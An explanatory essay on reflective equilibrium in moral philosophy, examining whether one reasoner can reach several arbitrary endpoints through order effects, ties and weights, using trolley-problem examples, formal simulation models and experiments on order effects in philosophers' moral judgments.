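# Wide reflective equilibrium and procedural remedies against arbitrary endpoints of moral reflection

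## What is reflective equilibrium, and when is its endpoint arbitrary?

Reflective equilibrium is a method of moral reasoning in which a person adjusts her judgments about cases and her general principles until they agree. If a principle she likes conflicts with her judgment about a case, she decides which to revise. Nelson Goodman described the procedure in the 1950s as a way of justifying rules of logic. John Rawls applied it to ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, and philosophers use it far more often than they say. Anyone who tests a principle against examples, and then either amends the principle or accepts what it implies, is probably using the method.

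A well-known weakness of the method is that the same person, starting from the same judgments, may reach different endpoints depending on which question she took up first or how she happened to settle a conflict. She could try four remedies. She can bring in rival theories from outside the immediate topic, as Norman Daniels recommended. She can shuffle the order of the questions, or repeat the whole reflection many times. She can also measure how far apart the results lie (their dispersion) and treat it as a sign of indeterminacy, meaning that her values don't imply any single right answer. Whether any of these remedies helps depends on what is wrong with having several results, which is less obvious than it seems.

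### Judgments, principles and background theories

Goodman's version concerned rules of inference and the particular inferences they allow. We change a rule when it allows an inference we cannot accept, and we give up an inference when it breaks a rule we refuse to change. If we would accept either change, Goodman's formula doesn't determine which one to make.

Rawls kept the back-and-forth but limited the judgments in it to considered judgments. These are moral judgments a person makes in good conditions for judging, when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and doesn't stand to gain from the answer. They can be about a single act or a sweeping moral claim. A judgment differs from a principle because she actually holds the judgment, while the principle is a candidate summary of what she holds. Both are open to revision, and Rawls called even our firmest convictions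 only "provisional fixed points".

A person is in narrow reflective equilibrium when her principles match her considered judgments and she has appealed to nothing further. She changes her initial judgments only a little, to smooth out irregularities, so she ends up with a tidier version of what she already thought.

To reach wide reflective equilibrium, someone must also weigh rival principles and the arguments for and against them. She also draws on background theories, which are moral or non-moral theories that bear on which principles to accept, such as theories of what a person is or how intuitions arise. She reaches equilibrium when her judgments, principles and background theories all agree. Nobody can do this in its pure form, since it would mean considering every plausible principle and every relevant argument. Rawls himself compared his theory of justice with only a few familiar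 rivals.

A path is one complete run of reflection, including the order of questions and every choice the reasoner makes when claims conflict. An endpoint is the set of judgments and principles the reasoner settles on at the end of a path. The method is path-dependent if different paths from the same starting point lead to different endpoints.

### One person, several endpoints

Critics have complained since the 1970s that reflective equilibrium has no unique result, often without distinguishing divergence between people from the possibility that one person could reach different results. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, sort the ways in which reasoners can diverge. Reasoners may have different aims, background theories or starting judgments. Such divergence is not very surprising, since most theories of justification allow that two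 people with different evidence can each be justified in believing different things. But reasoners who share all three may still diverge because they made the adjustments differently. This can happen to one person on two occasions, and it is the harder case because no difference of outlook explains the result.

Rawls conceded that there may be no unique equilibrium even for one person, and that the "course of reflection itself" may affect the principles she settles on. He then set the matter aside, writing that reflective equilibrium is "a kind of psychology" and does not presuppose objective moral truths. That is true, but it doesn't resolve the problem, because a psychologist who wants to describe someone's moral outlook also has a problem if the description depends on the order of the interview questions.

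Rawls was interested in the moral views a person would have in wide equilibrium, after considering every reasonable argument, rather than the views she happens to have now. In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson replies that there is probably no such thing as "the views she would have", because she may settle on different theories depending on the order in which she hears the arguments. In that case there are facts about what she would believe after hearing them in a particular order, but no further fact about what she would believe in equilibrium. He puts this more strongly in his abstract, where he says he can find nothing "even minimally determinate" enough to count as someone's psychology in that state.

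In 2004, Daniel Bonevac raised the worry that the endpoint may depend on the order in which conflicts are resolved. As Beisbart and Brun report it, a real reasoner finds several conflicts among her beliefs at once and must decide which to tackle first, but she cannot trace where every other order would lead. McPherson, citing Bonevac, warns that rules of revision designed to give the same result in any order typically have other objectionable features in formal models.

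Even when the order is fixed, a reasoner can often resolve a conflict in more than one way, and the classic descriptions of reflective equilibrium let her choose. McPherson thinks they give her far too much freedom. He imagines a man called Joe who notices a conflict in his views about capital punishment, responds by forming an unrelated belief about the value of art, and on reflection thinks this response is reasonable. Rawls's account gives no grounds for rejecting it.

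Path dependence seems clearly possible, but its size is uncertain. McPherson cites evidence that people judge certain pairs of thought experiments differently depending on which they meet first, and he infers that long sequences of arguments would not converge on one theory or even on a cluster of similar ones. This inference goes well beyond the evidence, since long reflection might magnify small order effects or wash them out. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, report a simulation study in which one starting point led to a single result fairly often, though not always.

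### Three claims that cannot all stand

A small example shows the mechanism with everything else stripped away. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Consider three claims:

- A: You may divert the trolley onto a side track, killing one person to save the five.
- B: If you may divert it, you may push a man off a bridge to stop it.
- C: You may not push him.

Each has some appeal, and any two are consistent, but the three together are inconsistent because A and B imply that you may push the man.

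A simple reasoner might consider the claims one at a time, accepting each unless it conflicts with those she has already accepted, and never revisiting a decision. She always accepts the first two claims, whichever they are, and rejects the last. The six possible orders therefore lead to three endpoints, with two orders leading to each.

| Orders | Claim she drops | Her endpoint | A philosopher in that position |
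|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and B, A, C | C | You may divert and you may push | Peter Singer |
| A, C, B and C, A, B | B | You may divert but not push | Frances Kamm |
| B, C, A and C, B, A | A | You may neither divert nor push | Judith Jarvis Thomson (2008) |

All three have serious defenders. Singer thinks our horror at pushing the man is a product of evolution. Our ancestors long lived with violence done by hand, but killing by throwing a railway switch became possible only in the last couple of centuries, and Singer sees no moral significance in that difference. If he is right, it gives us no reason to treat the two cases differently, and C is false. Kamm instead defends treating them differently. She has developed intricate principles about how one may bring about a death, and on her view they allow diverting the trolley but forbid pushing the man, so B is false.

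Thomson is the most interesting of the three because she changed her mind. For years she held that a bystander may divert the trolley. In 2008 she argued that he may not, because if he would not be willing to turn it on himself to save the five, he has no business turning it on someone else.

Ordinary readers are also drawn to more than one answer. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) opens with someone who wavers between pushing the man, because she would have diverted the trolley, and refusing, because pushing involves her more directly. In the example's terms, she can't decide whether to drop C or B.

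The procedure is a caricature, since real people go back over earlier answers and hold some claims more firmly than others. Still, the reasoner has the same claims and the same rule for handling conflicts in all six runs, so whether she ends up willing to push a man to his death depends only on the order.

### Where the variation comes from

Order is only one of the things that can differ between paths. There are at least six:

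- Her starting judgments. She may begin from different opinions on different days, or let different ones in. Rawls would discard judgments made with hesitation, and Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to throw a judgment out in advance. The choice can matter a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone with far-right commitments who also feels a faint, unsure attraction to equality. Rawls's filter would remove the attraction before any principle could come to its support.
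- The order of questions. This covers which case she thinks about first, which argument she hears first and which conflict she tries to settle first.
- Choices at ties. Two repairs may seem equally good, or she may have no way of comparing them. She has to pick one anyway.
- The weights she gives to competing aims. She wants principles that are simple, precise, broad in scope and easy to apply, and she also wants to respect the judgments she began with. These aims conflict. A principle that is easy to apply, Beisbart and Brun note, may be less accurate than one might hope.
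- The considerations on the table. Nobody has met every argument. Which rival principles and theories she weighs depends partly on what she has happened to read.
- The stopping point. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, observes that philosophers usually mean a temporary state of coherence, which new thoughts may upset, while many of the forum's members mean a final state that comes after all possible moral arguments. A reasoner who stops at the first coherent view she finds may never meet the argument that would have moved her.

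These six are not equally serious. Ties are the clearest problem, because if two repairs are equal in every respect she cares about, then whatever leads her to choose one is something she doesn't care about. The weights are less clearly a problem. If she values simplicity, and simplicity leads her to Singer's view, she can give that as her reason and stand by it. McPherson points out that a method which favors plausible general principles over judgments about cases makes consequentialism much easier to defend and theories like Kamm's much harder, so a dispute over the weights can be a real philosophical dispute.

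Even the order in which someone considers cases is sometimes relevant. Some philosophers have proposed a "directed" reflective equilibrium, which takes up cases in a planned sequence. Someone who thinks there is a good reason to consider simple cases before complicated ones won't be troubled to learn that a haphazard order would have led her to a different endpoint.

### When several endpoints amount to arbitrariness

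An endpoint is arbitrary if it would have been different had something the reasoner herself considers irrelevant been different. Showing that she could have reached another endpoint therefore doesn't show that hers is arbitrary. Thomson reached two endpoints during her career, but she abandoned the first because of an argument, which she would hardly call irrelevant. Our simple reasoner can't offer such a reason for her endpoint. She thinks you may push the man partly because she thought about pushing last.

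T. M. Scanlon has suggested a test for disagreements between people that works just as well for one person comparing two paths of reflection. The reasoner identifies where the paths split. They may have begun with different judgments, revised them differently, or considered different principles. At each split, she asks which decision was better. Often one will look like a mistake, and she can correct it. Scanlon concludes that if she remains content with both decisions, both views are justified, which is pluralism rather than a failure of the method.

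Beisbart and Brun defend a similar view. They compare the situation to quantum mechanics, where physicists have several quite different solutions to the measurement problem (the puzzle of how a measurement comes to have one definite result). Each solution does better than its rivals by some standards and worse by others, and nobody thinks this calls for a new theory of justification. Every account of justification also has to accept that minds are limited. Beisbart and Brun leave open whether a reasoner who knows that her evidence doesn't settle the matter should count herself as less justified.

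The comparison works well for ties and for weights, but it is less reassuring about order. A physicist who discovered that he preferred one interpretation only because he had read about it first would at least look at the others again before calling himself a pluralist. The claim that several positions are justified also does not explain why a person should act on the one she happened to reach, which matters for decisions such as whether to push someone off a bridge.

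An endpoint can still be arbitrary even if it is the only one a person would reach. Suppose a woman arrives at the same view whatever order she considers the questions in, but only because of a starting judgment that a charming uncle persuaded her to accept. If she thinks his charm has nothing to do with ethics, her endpoint is arbitrary however many times she repeats the reflection. Catherine Elgin expresses the underlying worry when she calls our existing opinions "vulnerable to vagaries of history and personality".

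This gives a way of judging remedies. A remedy reduces arbitrariness if irrelevant factors stop changing the answer. Suppose the reasoner with the three claims realizes that she was never very sure of B, and decides that when claims conflict she will drop the one she trusts least. All six orders now end with A and C. (This works only if her confidence doesn't itself depend on the order in which she met the claims.)

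A remedy reveals arbitrariness if it leaves the variation in place but reports it. She might keep her old procedure, go through all six orders, and report that two of them lead to each endpoint. This brings her no closer to knowing whether to push the man, but it shows her and anyone considering her advice that her conviction was an accident of order.

A remedy hides arbitrariness if the variation remains but the user no longer sees it. For example, she could always consider the claims in alphabetical order. She would then conclude every time that you may push the man. If she had chosen reverse alphabetical order, she would have concluded every time that you may not even divert the trolley.

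## How often does one starting point lead to several endpoints?

The reasoner with the three claims about the trolley unsurprisingly had several possible endpoints, since she took the claims in whatever order they came and never went back. A more careful reasoner might do better, and two computer models give some idea of how much. In the first, the reasoner compares every available option at each step. When she reaches an endpoint that meets the model's highest standard, it is usually the only such endpoint she could have reached. In the second, she takes cases one at a time, and her endpoints vary widely unless almost everything about her reflection stays the same.

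### A reasoner who compares every option

Beisbart, Betz and Brun describe the first model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). Its topic, which stays fixed throughout, consists of a pool of sentences, their negations, and a list of valid arguments that connect them. The reasoner's commitments are the sentences she currently accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may conflict in less obvious ways that only the arguments reveal. Her theory is a set of sentences from the same pool that serve as her principles, and it must be fully consistent. The model includes background theories only if someone builds them into the arguments, so it is a model of narrow reflective equilibrium.

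The reasoner has three aims:

- Account: her theory should imply her commitments, and preferably nothing else.
- Systematicity: her theory should have few principles and many consequences.
- Faithfulness: she should keep the commitments she started with. Adding new ones costs nothing.

Each aim has a maximum score of 1. The three weights add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the scores measures how good her overall position is.

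She starts with her commitments and picks the theory that gives the highest total. Then she holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest total. She alternates between these steps until neither changes anything. The total never falls and the pool is finite, so she always stops. If several options tie for best and her current one isn't among them, she picks one of them at random.

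She may not stop at the best available position. She changes her theory or her commitments but never both at once, so she can get stuck in a position that only a simultaneous change would improve. Beisbart and colleagues call a position with the highest possible total a global optimum. They call it a full equilibrium if the theory also implies all of her commitments and nothing else. On one small topic with 500 random starting points, 95% of the stopping points were global optima.

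Order plays no part in this model, because at each step the reasoner surveys every possible theory or every possible set of commitments. Her path can divide only when options tie. Order produced the three endpoints from the three trolley claims, so any variation in this model has a different cause.

Ties can still matter a lot. In an example from Beisbart and colleagues, relabelled here, the reasoner accepts five judgments, *a* to *e*, and has two candidate principles that contradict each other. P implies *a*, *b* and *c* but rules out *d*. Q implies *c*, *d* and *e* but rules out *b*. At the first step "P plus *e*" and "Q plus *a*" score equally well, so she draws one at random. She later drops *e* or *a* from her principles because one principle is simpler than two, which leaves P alone or Q alone. The draw therefore decides whether she accepts *b* and rejects *d* or the reverse, although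 nothing she cares about favors either endpoint.

### Four sentences about killing one to save five

A small piece of Thomson's 2008 argument about the trolley shows the arithmetic. The pool has four sentences and their negations:

- Judge: a judge must not have an innocent person framed and executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- Switch: a bystander may divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
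- Bridge: a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to save the five.
- Principle: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Principle implies Judge and Bridge, and it implies that Switch is false. The reasoner initially accepts Judge, Switch and Bridge and has no view about Principle. Her weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

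The scores work as follows, where N is the number of sentences without their negations (here 4):

- Account is 1 − (*d*/N)². To get *d*, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which she has no view.
- Systematicity is 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *c* is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
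- Faithfulness is 1 − (*m*/N)², where *m* is the number of starting commitments she has dropped or reversed.

First she looks for a theory. She could use her three judgments as three principles, which would fit them almost perfectly but wouldn't be very systematic, and would score 0.909. Principle alone contradicts Switch, but it is a single sentence that settles everything else, and it scores 0.942, so she adopts it. Next she reconsiders her commitments. If she gives up Switch and accepts Principle, her account score rises to 1 and she loses only a little faithfulness, for a total of 0.994. Changing her theory or her commitments again wouldn't raise the total, and no other position scores higher, so she is in full equilibrium. She believes that the bystander may not divert the trolley.

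Now suppose she cares much more about keeping her starting judgments, with weights of 0.35 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.55 for faithfulness. In the first step, she instead uses her three judgments as her theory. She rejects Principle because it conflicts with Switch, and stops at a score of 0.975.

| Where she might end up | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total, first weights | Total, second weights |
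|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle is her theory and she gives up Switch | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | **0.994** | 0.966 |
| Her three judgments are her theory and she rejects Principle | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.975 |
| Principle is her theory but she still accepts Switch | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 | **0.978** |

This example has no ties, and each set of weights leads to exactly one endpoint. The two endpoints differ on whether the bystander may divert the trolley. Counting endpoints per starting point with the weights held fixed would therefore show no variation.

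In the last row of the table, under the second weights, the highest total belongs to a position in which the reasoner accepts both a principle and a judgment that the principle rules out. She doesn't reach this position because she would have to change her theory and her commitments at the same time. Beisbart and colleagues don't count such a position as a reflective equilibrium, because they require consistency as well as the highest total. By their definition, this starting point has no reflective equilibrium under the second weights, although the reasoner does stop revising her views.

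### Thousands of random topics

Simulations from 2023 ran the model with the first set of weights on 13,000 randomly generated topics. Each topic had seven sentences without content, linked by five to eight arguments. For each topic, the program drew two random sets of starting commitments, for a total of 26,000 set-ups. Whenever the reasoner faced a tie, the program followed every branch.

Of the 26,000 set-ups, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77%) led to exactly one. In the other 23%, a single reasoner with fixed weights and arguments could reach two or more endpoints that were equally good by every standard she had. Which one she reached depended only on a random draw, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

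The 77% deserves some caution because it excludes the set-ups that reached no full equilibrium, which were nearly half of the total. Excluding them is reasonable if the question is whether the method can justify conflicting views. A reasoner who stops short of full equilibrium can still improve her position by her own standards, so it seems unfair to blame the method for where she stopped. The exclusion is less reasonable if the question is how likely a person is to end up somewhere else on another day, because she would still act on an imperfect endpoint. The weights also came from a search for values that often produce full equilibria, so other weights would probably have excluded even more set-ups.

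The simulations also compared the two starting points drawn for each topic. This comparison is relevant to one person as well as two, since one person's starting judgments can vary. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria were the same in 648 of those pairs, or 27%. Consistency is a less demanding standard than complete agreement. Across all the pairs that reached full equilibrium, only 7% of the starting positions were consistent with each other, compared with 31% of the endpoints. Reflection brought the reasoners closer together but usually left them with some disagreement.

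A second experiment tested every possible starting point for 30 topics, 2,186 per topic. In the median topic, 870 of these starting points led to full equilibrium, reaching only about 22 different endpoints. This counts against the old complaint that reflective equilibrium just returns the views people started with. A preference for theories with few principles and many consequences eliminates most positions.

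Critics also say that the method can justify anything, and the results on this are mixed. In all 30 topics, every sentence was accepted at some endpoint and rejected at another, so with the right starting judgments a reasoner could defend either side of any question. But only 8 of 30,879 individual starting points had endpoints that, between them, included every sentence and its negation. This is a very weak test, because someone whose endpoints agree about everything except whether to push the man off the bridge passes it and still doesn't know whether to push him.

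### Other weights and less capable reasoners

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tried 36 combinations of weights on topics of six to nine sentences, for a total of 576,000 set-ups. They tested the original model and three variants. The first variant uses unsquared penalties instead of squared ones, the second lets the reasoner change her mind about only one sentence at a time, and the third does both.

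In 58% of the set-ups, more than one position tied for the highest total, and the average number of top positions was about five. The reasoner can't reach all of these from where she starts, and in the original model she could reach about half.

The average number of endpoints in the original model ranged from 1 to 17, depending on the weights. It was about two near the weights used in the 2023 simulations. It was highest when systematicity had a weight of 0.8, probably because any theory with a single principle gets the maximum score for systematicity, however little follows from it. A reasoner who cares about little else therefore has many theories to choose from and no reason to prefer one. In the 2023 simulations, giving systematicity more weight made the endpoints of different reasoners more compatible, but too much weight seems to give each reasoner more endpoints of her own.

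She did worse in the more realistic variant, where she can change only one sentence at a time. With squared penalties, only 33% of her endpoints were global optima, compared with 76% in the original, and she did worse as topics grew larger. Near the 2023 weights, she had about four endpoints on average instead of two. The aims and arguments are the same in both versions, so the extra endpoints come from her limited view of the options.

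When the reasoner changes one sentence at a time and the penalties are plain, many combinations of weights give almost exactly one endpoint per starting point. In most of these combinations, faithfulness outweighs account, and the reasoner keeps every judgment she started with, even when they contradict one another. About 55% of the starting points were consistent, and only about 54% of the endpoints were. The endpoints are nearly unique because she hardly changes her position, so their uniqueness doesn't show that the method is useful.

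Freivogel and Cacean declined to draw general conclusions about how well the variants perform because the results depended so heavily on the set-up. The same caution applies to the 77% figure, which holds for one set of weights and one way of generating topics.

### A reasoner who takes cases one at a time

People rarely consider all the relevant cases at once. They think of one, adjust their views, and then think of another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter model this kind of reflection.

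A case in their model is a string of five yes-or-no features. One feature might be whether the agent touches the victim, and another whether the threat already existed. This gives 32 possible cases. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the share of features that may differ from the central case. The rule "YYYYY, tolerance 0.2" covers the central case and the five cases that differ from it in one feature. There are 128 possible rules, excluding those that cover every case or none.

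The reasoner starts with a rule and goes through the cases one by one. Some cases come with an intuition that she should accept or reject them, and others come with none. If she has no intuition, or if her intuition agrees with the rule, she follows the rule. If they conflict, she has four options:

- She can move the central case.
- She can widen or narrow the tolerance.
- She can suppress the intuition and follow the rule.
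- She can postpone the case. When it comes up again, she ignores the intuition.

She never reopens a case she has decided, and she can change her rule only in ways that fit her earlier verdicts. This guarantees that she reaches an equilibrium. It also makes her rather like the reasoner with the three trolley claims.

She can often resolve a single conflict in several ways. Suppose her rule is "YYYYY, tolerance 0.2" and she meets NNYYY, which she feels she should accept. The rule excludes it because it differs in two features. She could make the rule include it by raising her tolerance to 0.4, or by moving the central case to NYYYY or YNYYY. Now she meets NYNYY, about which she has no intuition. She accepts it if she raised her tolerance or moved to NYYYY, and rejects it if she moved to YNYYY. That verdict is permanent, so every later change to her rule must be consistent with it.

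To study whether a community would come to agree, Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with ten reasoners at a time, who never communicated, and counted how many different endpoints the ten reached. But if all ten have the same starting rule, intuitions and habits, they can equally well represent one person who reflects ten times.

When the reasoners had little in common, ten of them reached close to ten endpoints on average. Sharing a starting rule reduced that number most. Averaged over the other settings, even the highest number of endpoints for groups with the same starting rule was lower than the lowest for groups with different ones. Agreeing on which features mattered most also reduced the number slightly, because the reasoners then altered their central cases in similar ways. Reasoners who usually adjusted their tolerance reached fewer endpoints than those who usually moved the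 central case, because a tolerance can only go up or down, while a central case can change in five places.

Reasoners who considered the cases in the same order still diverged, because a little randomness in how they handled conflicts was enough to separate them. Different orders increased the divergence. Sharing a starting rule brought their final rules closer together than sharing an order did. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried a looser standard, on which two rules overlap if they have the same tolerance and their central cases differ in at most two features. Even when reasoners shared both the starting rule and the order, more often than not their final rules didn't overlap.

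The number of endpoints became small only when the reasoners shared the same starting rule, habits, ranking of features, number of intuitions and order of cases. Even then a single endpoint wasn't guaranteed, and reasoners who chose their responses at random did worst. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to meet such conditions. They are right about a community, but one person who reflects twice has a better chance of meeting them, since she brings the same intuitions and probably similar habits each time, although she may well meet the cases in a different order.

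### Why more intuitions led to more disagreement

The reasoners diverged more when they had more intuitions. This is the most surprising result, because intuitions are the data that principles have to fit, and more data usually narrows the range of theories.

In this model, intuitions mainly create opportunities to diverge. If a group shares a rule and has no intuitions, everyone sorts the cases by that rule, so they all agree. Each intuition that conflicts with the rule forces a choice among the four options. That choice may change the rule, which changes how the reasoner sorts later cases and where the next conflict comes up. A reasoner with more intuitions has to make more of these choices.

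A further reason is that the computer assigned intuitions at random in most of the runs, which limits how much the result can tell us about ethics. No rule underlay the intuitions, so the reasoners had nothing to discover, and there was no reason to expect more evidence to lead them to the same place. Baumgaertner and Lassiter saw this problem and tried giving the intuitions a pattern. A case could seem acceptable only if its last feature was a yes, and unacceptable only if it was a no. The pattern helped when intuitions were rare, but the benefit disappeared once more than about a tenth of the cases came with an intuition.

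They compare the extra intuitions to noise that drowns out a signal. But the reasoners also could not express the principle that their evidence supported. A rule in this model only counts how many of the five features differ from the central case, so no rule can cover all and only the cases whose last feature is a yes. If the model had allowed rules about single features, more intuitions might well have led the reasoners to converge.

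### Why the two models give different impressions

The 2023 simulations suggest that reflective equilibrium does fairly well, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter find agreement "surprisingly difficult". These results partly answer different questions. The simulations tested whether one starting point has a single best endpoint and whether reflection brings two reasoners closer together. Baumgaertner and Lassiter tested whether ten reasoners all end up with the same rule, which is much harder to achieve.

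The reasoners also differ in three ways that affect the result. In the first model chance enters only at exact ties, but in the second it can affect every conflict between a rule and an intuition. The first reasoner can revise anything she has accepted, while the second must keep her earlier verdicts. The first reasoner also looks for simple theories that explain a lot, which rules out most positions before she starts. The second has no such preference, because all 128 rules are equally simple.

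Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against ranking the models, since each represents a different kind of reflection. Still, the one-sentence-at-a-time variant that Freivogel and Cacean tested lies between them, and near the 2023 weights it roughly doubled the number of endpoints. This suggests that much of the difference between the models comes from how many options a reasoner can consider at once. A real person is closer to the second model in this respect. For one 25-sentence reconstruction of Thomson's trolley article, a reasoner in the first model would have to compare roughly 850 billion sets of commitments every time she reconsidered her judgments.

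### What seven sentences and five features cannot show

These percentages are not estimates of how often real people would reach different endpoints. The topics are tiny, and the arguments in the first model are random, whereas real moral arguments tend to cluster around a few ideas such as harm, consent and fairness. It is unclear whether the percentages would be higher or lower on a realistic topic.

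Two positions can tie in more ways when there are more sentences, which suggests that real topics would have more endpoints. But the first model leaves out how firmly people hold their judgments, and differences in firmness would break many of the ties. Freivogel and Cacean found that the number of top-scoring positions didn't depend on whether a topic had six sentences or nine, but that range is too narrow to infer much about twenty-five sentences, let alone the hundred or more elements in one detailed application of the method.

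Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider it safe to infer that real people would converge even less than the reasoners in their model, because real people lack the simplifications that help those reasoners reach an equilibrium. This doesn't quite follow. A simplification can help a reasoner settle somewhere without helping her settle in the same place each time. For example, the ban on reopening old cases guarantees that she finishes, but it also preserves the effects of whatever she happened to decide first. If she could reopen those cases, she might take longer to settle but reach fewer different endpoints.

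## How much does the order of questions change moral judgments in people and language models?

Order changes the moral judgments of professional philosophers about as much as those of other people. In the best-studied example, the share of people who judge two trolley cases alike rises by about 20 percentage points when they see the cases in one order instead of the other. Reordering the same considerations also changes language models' recommendations. But most of this evidence concerns single answers given within a few minutes, and a person could revise many such answers before reaching an endpoint.

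### Two trolley cases in two orders

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral cases to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. One pair was diverting a trolley (Switch) and pushing a man into its path (Push). Some participants saw Switch first and others saw Push first, and all rated both actions on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The table shows how many gave both actions the same rating.

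| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialize or are competent in ethics | 50% | 75% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% |

People who see Push first tend to say that pushing is bad, and then that diverting the trolley is similarly bad. People who see Switch first tend to say that diverting is fine, but they still don't approve of pushing. Opinions about Switch therefore depend on the order, while opinions about Push are fairly stable. Of the three trolley claims, order mostly determines whether people give up A (you may divert the trolley) or B (if you may divert it, you may push), and it rarely leads anyone to approve of pushing.

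At the end of the questionnaire, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect of achieving it. Many philosophers use the doctrine to explain why Push is worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first accepted the doctrine, but only 46% of those who had seen Push first. The order of these cases didn't affect non-philosophers' answers.

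The gap grew when the order of a second pair of cases influenced judgments in the same direction. This pair concerned moral luck, as when one drunk driver hits a tree and another hits a girl. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to judge the two cases in a pair differently, 70% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Double effect has no obvious connection to moral luck, and by this point everyone had read the same cases.

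Schwitzgebel's explanation is that philosophers are skilled at finding principles to rationalize judgments they have already made. If he is right, reflective equilibrium has a serious problem, because a philosopher who picks a principle to suit a judgment will find no conflict between the two that could alert her that the judgment depended on the order of the questions.

### What expertise and reflection changed

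Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had PhDs, and 921 academics from other fields. Half of the participants read instructions to consider arguments on both sides and imagine variants of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Half saw Push, and the rest saw Drop, in which a lever opens a trap door beneath the man.

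The order effect remained. On average, participants rated Switch 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, where 4 means neither good nor bad. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium-sized. The corresponding differences were 0.18 for Push and 0.31 for Drop. The share of participants who rated Push and Switch alike was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the share was 46% when Switch came first and 70% when it came second.

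The request to reflect raised the median time people spent on the first case from 49 to 98 seconds. It also made them less likely to rate the two cases alike: 39% of people asked to reflect did so, compared with 54% of those who weren't. But it didn't reduce the effect of order on their answers.

Order affected philosophers no less than other academics, and knowing the cases, claiming expertise or reporting an already stable opinion made no detectable difference. When Switch came second, the share who rated the cases alike rose from 26% to 56% among professors who specialized in ethics, and from 42% to 52% among all other philosophers. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant and was one of many that Schwitzgebel and Cushman checked, so it doesn't show that ethicists are more affected by order.

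The order effect on acceptance of the doctrine of double effect did not reappear. This time 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. With a sample this large, that result makes a 16-point effect like the earlier one very unlikely under the new conditions. But half the participants were now told to reflect, half saw Drop, and everyone answered questions about risky rescue programs before they reached the doctrine. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the earlier effect would recur there. The 2015 study also left out the moral luck cases, so it didn't retest the much larger gap between 70% and 28%.

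Participants' principles depended on which cases they had seen. Among non-philosophers, 60% accepted the doctrine after seeing Push, compared with 50% after seeing Drop. The man's death is the means of saving the five in both cases, so the doctrine treats them alike. People apparently used the doctrine to justify a reaction to physical contact.

### Learning from the first case

An order effect isn't always a mistake. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that people may learn something from the first case that properly changes their view of the second. In most of these experiments, participants rate the first case before seeing the second, so the two groups don't have the same information when they rate Switch.

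This is less plausible for philosophers, since 77% of those in the 2015 study already knew about trolley problems and double effect and had little to learn from another description of the footbridge. But the objection does make the results for the question about the doctrine matter most here, because an endpoint comes after someone has considered everything, and only that question was answered after participants had read all the cases. Its order effect failed to replicate.

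Thomson's change of mind about the bystander shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of order from the effect of argument. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci reports an experiment in which people considered either her question about self-sacrifice or the ordinary bystander case first. When they started with self-sacrifice, the intuition that the bystander may divert the trolley disappeared. Thomson would say the question gives people a reason to judge differently, while a critic could say it only changes their frame of mind. The experiment is compatible with both explanations.

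### How many judgments change

Some philosophers accept these findings but deny that they make moral judgment unreliable. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that even eyesight makes some errors, so we need to know how likely a judgment is to change. She discusses an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron in which participants considered three versions of a story about a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. The buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% judged the lie worse if told to a friend than to a stranger. When the friend came first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton subtracts one figure from the other and concludes that order would have changed about 22% of these judgments.

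McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answers. In the case of Nick's lie, 22% would change if order only ever changes answers in one direction. But suppose the 12% who saw no difference when the stranger came first would all have seen one in the other order, while another 34% would have gone from seeing a difference to seeing none. The group totals would be the same, but 46% would have changed their answers. The true figure could be anywhere from 22% to 46%, even before allowing for sampling error.

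The totals for the doctrine of double effect, 59% and 62%, likewise show that order had little effect on average, but not that each philosopher would have given the same answer in both orders. To find that out, researchers have to test the same people twice, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did for four kinds of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*.

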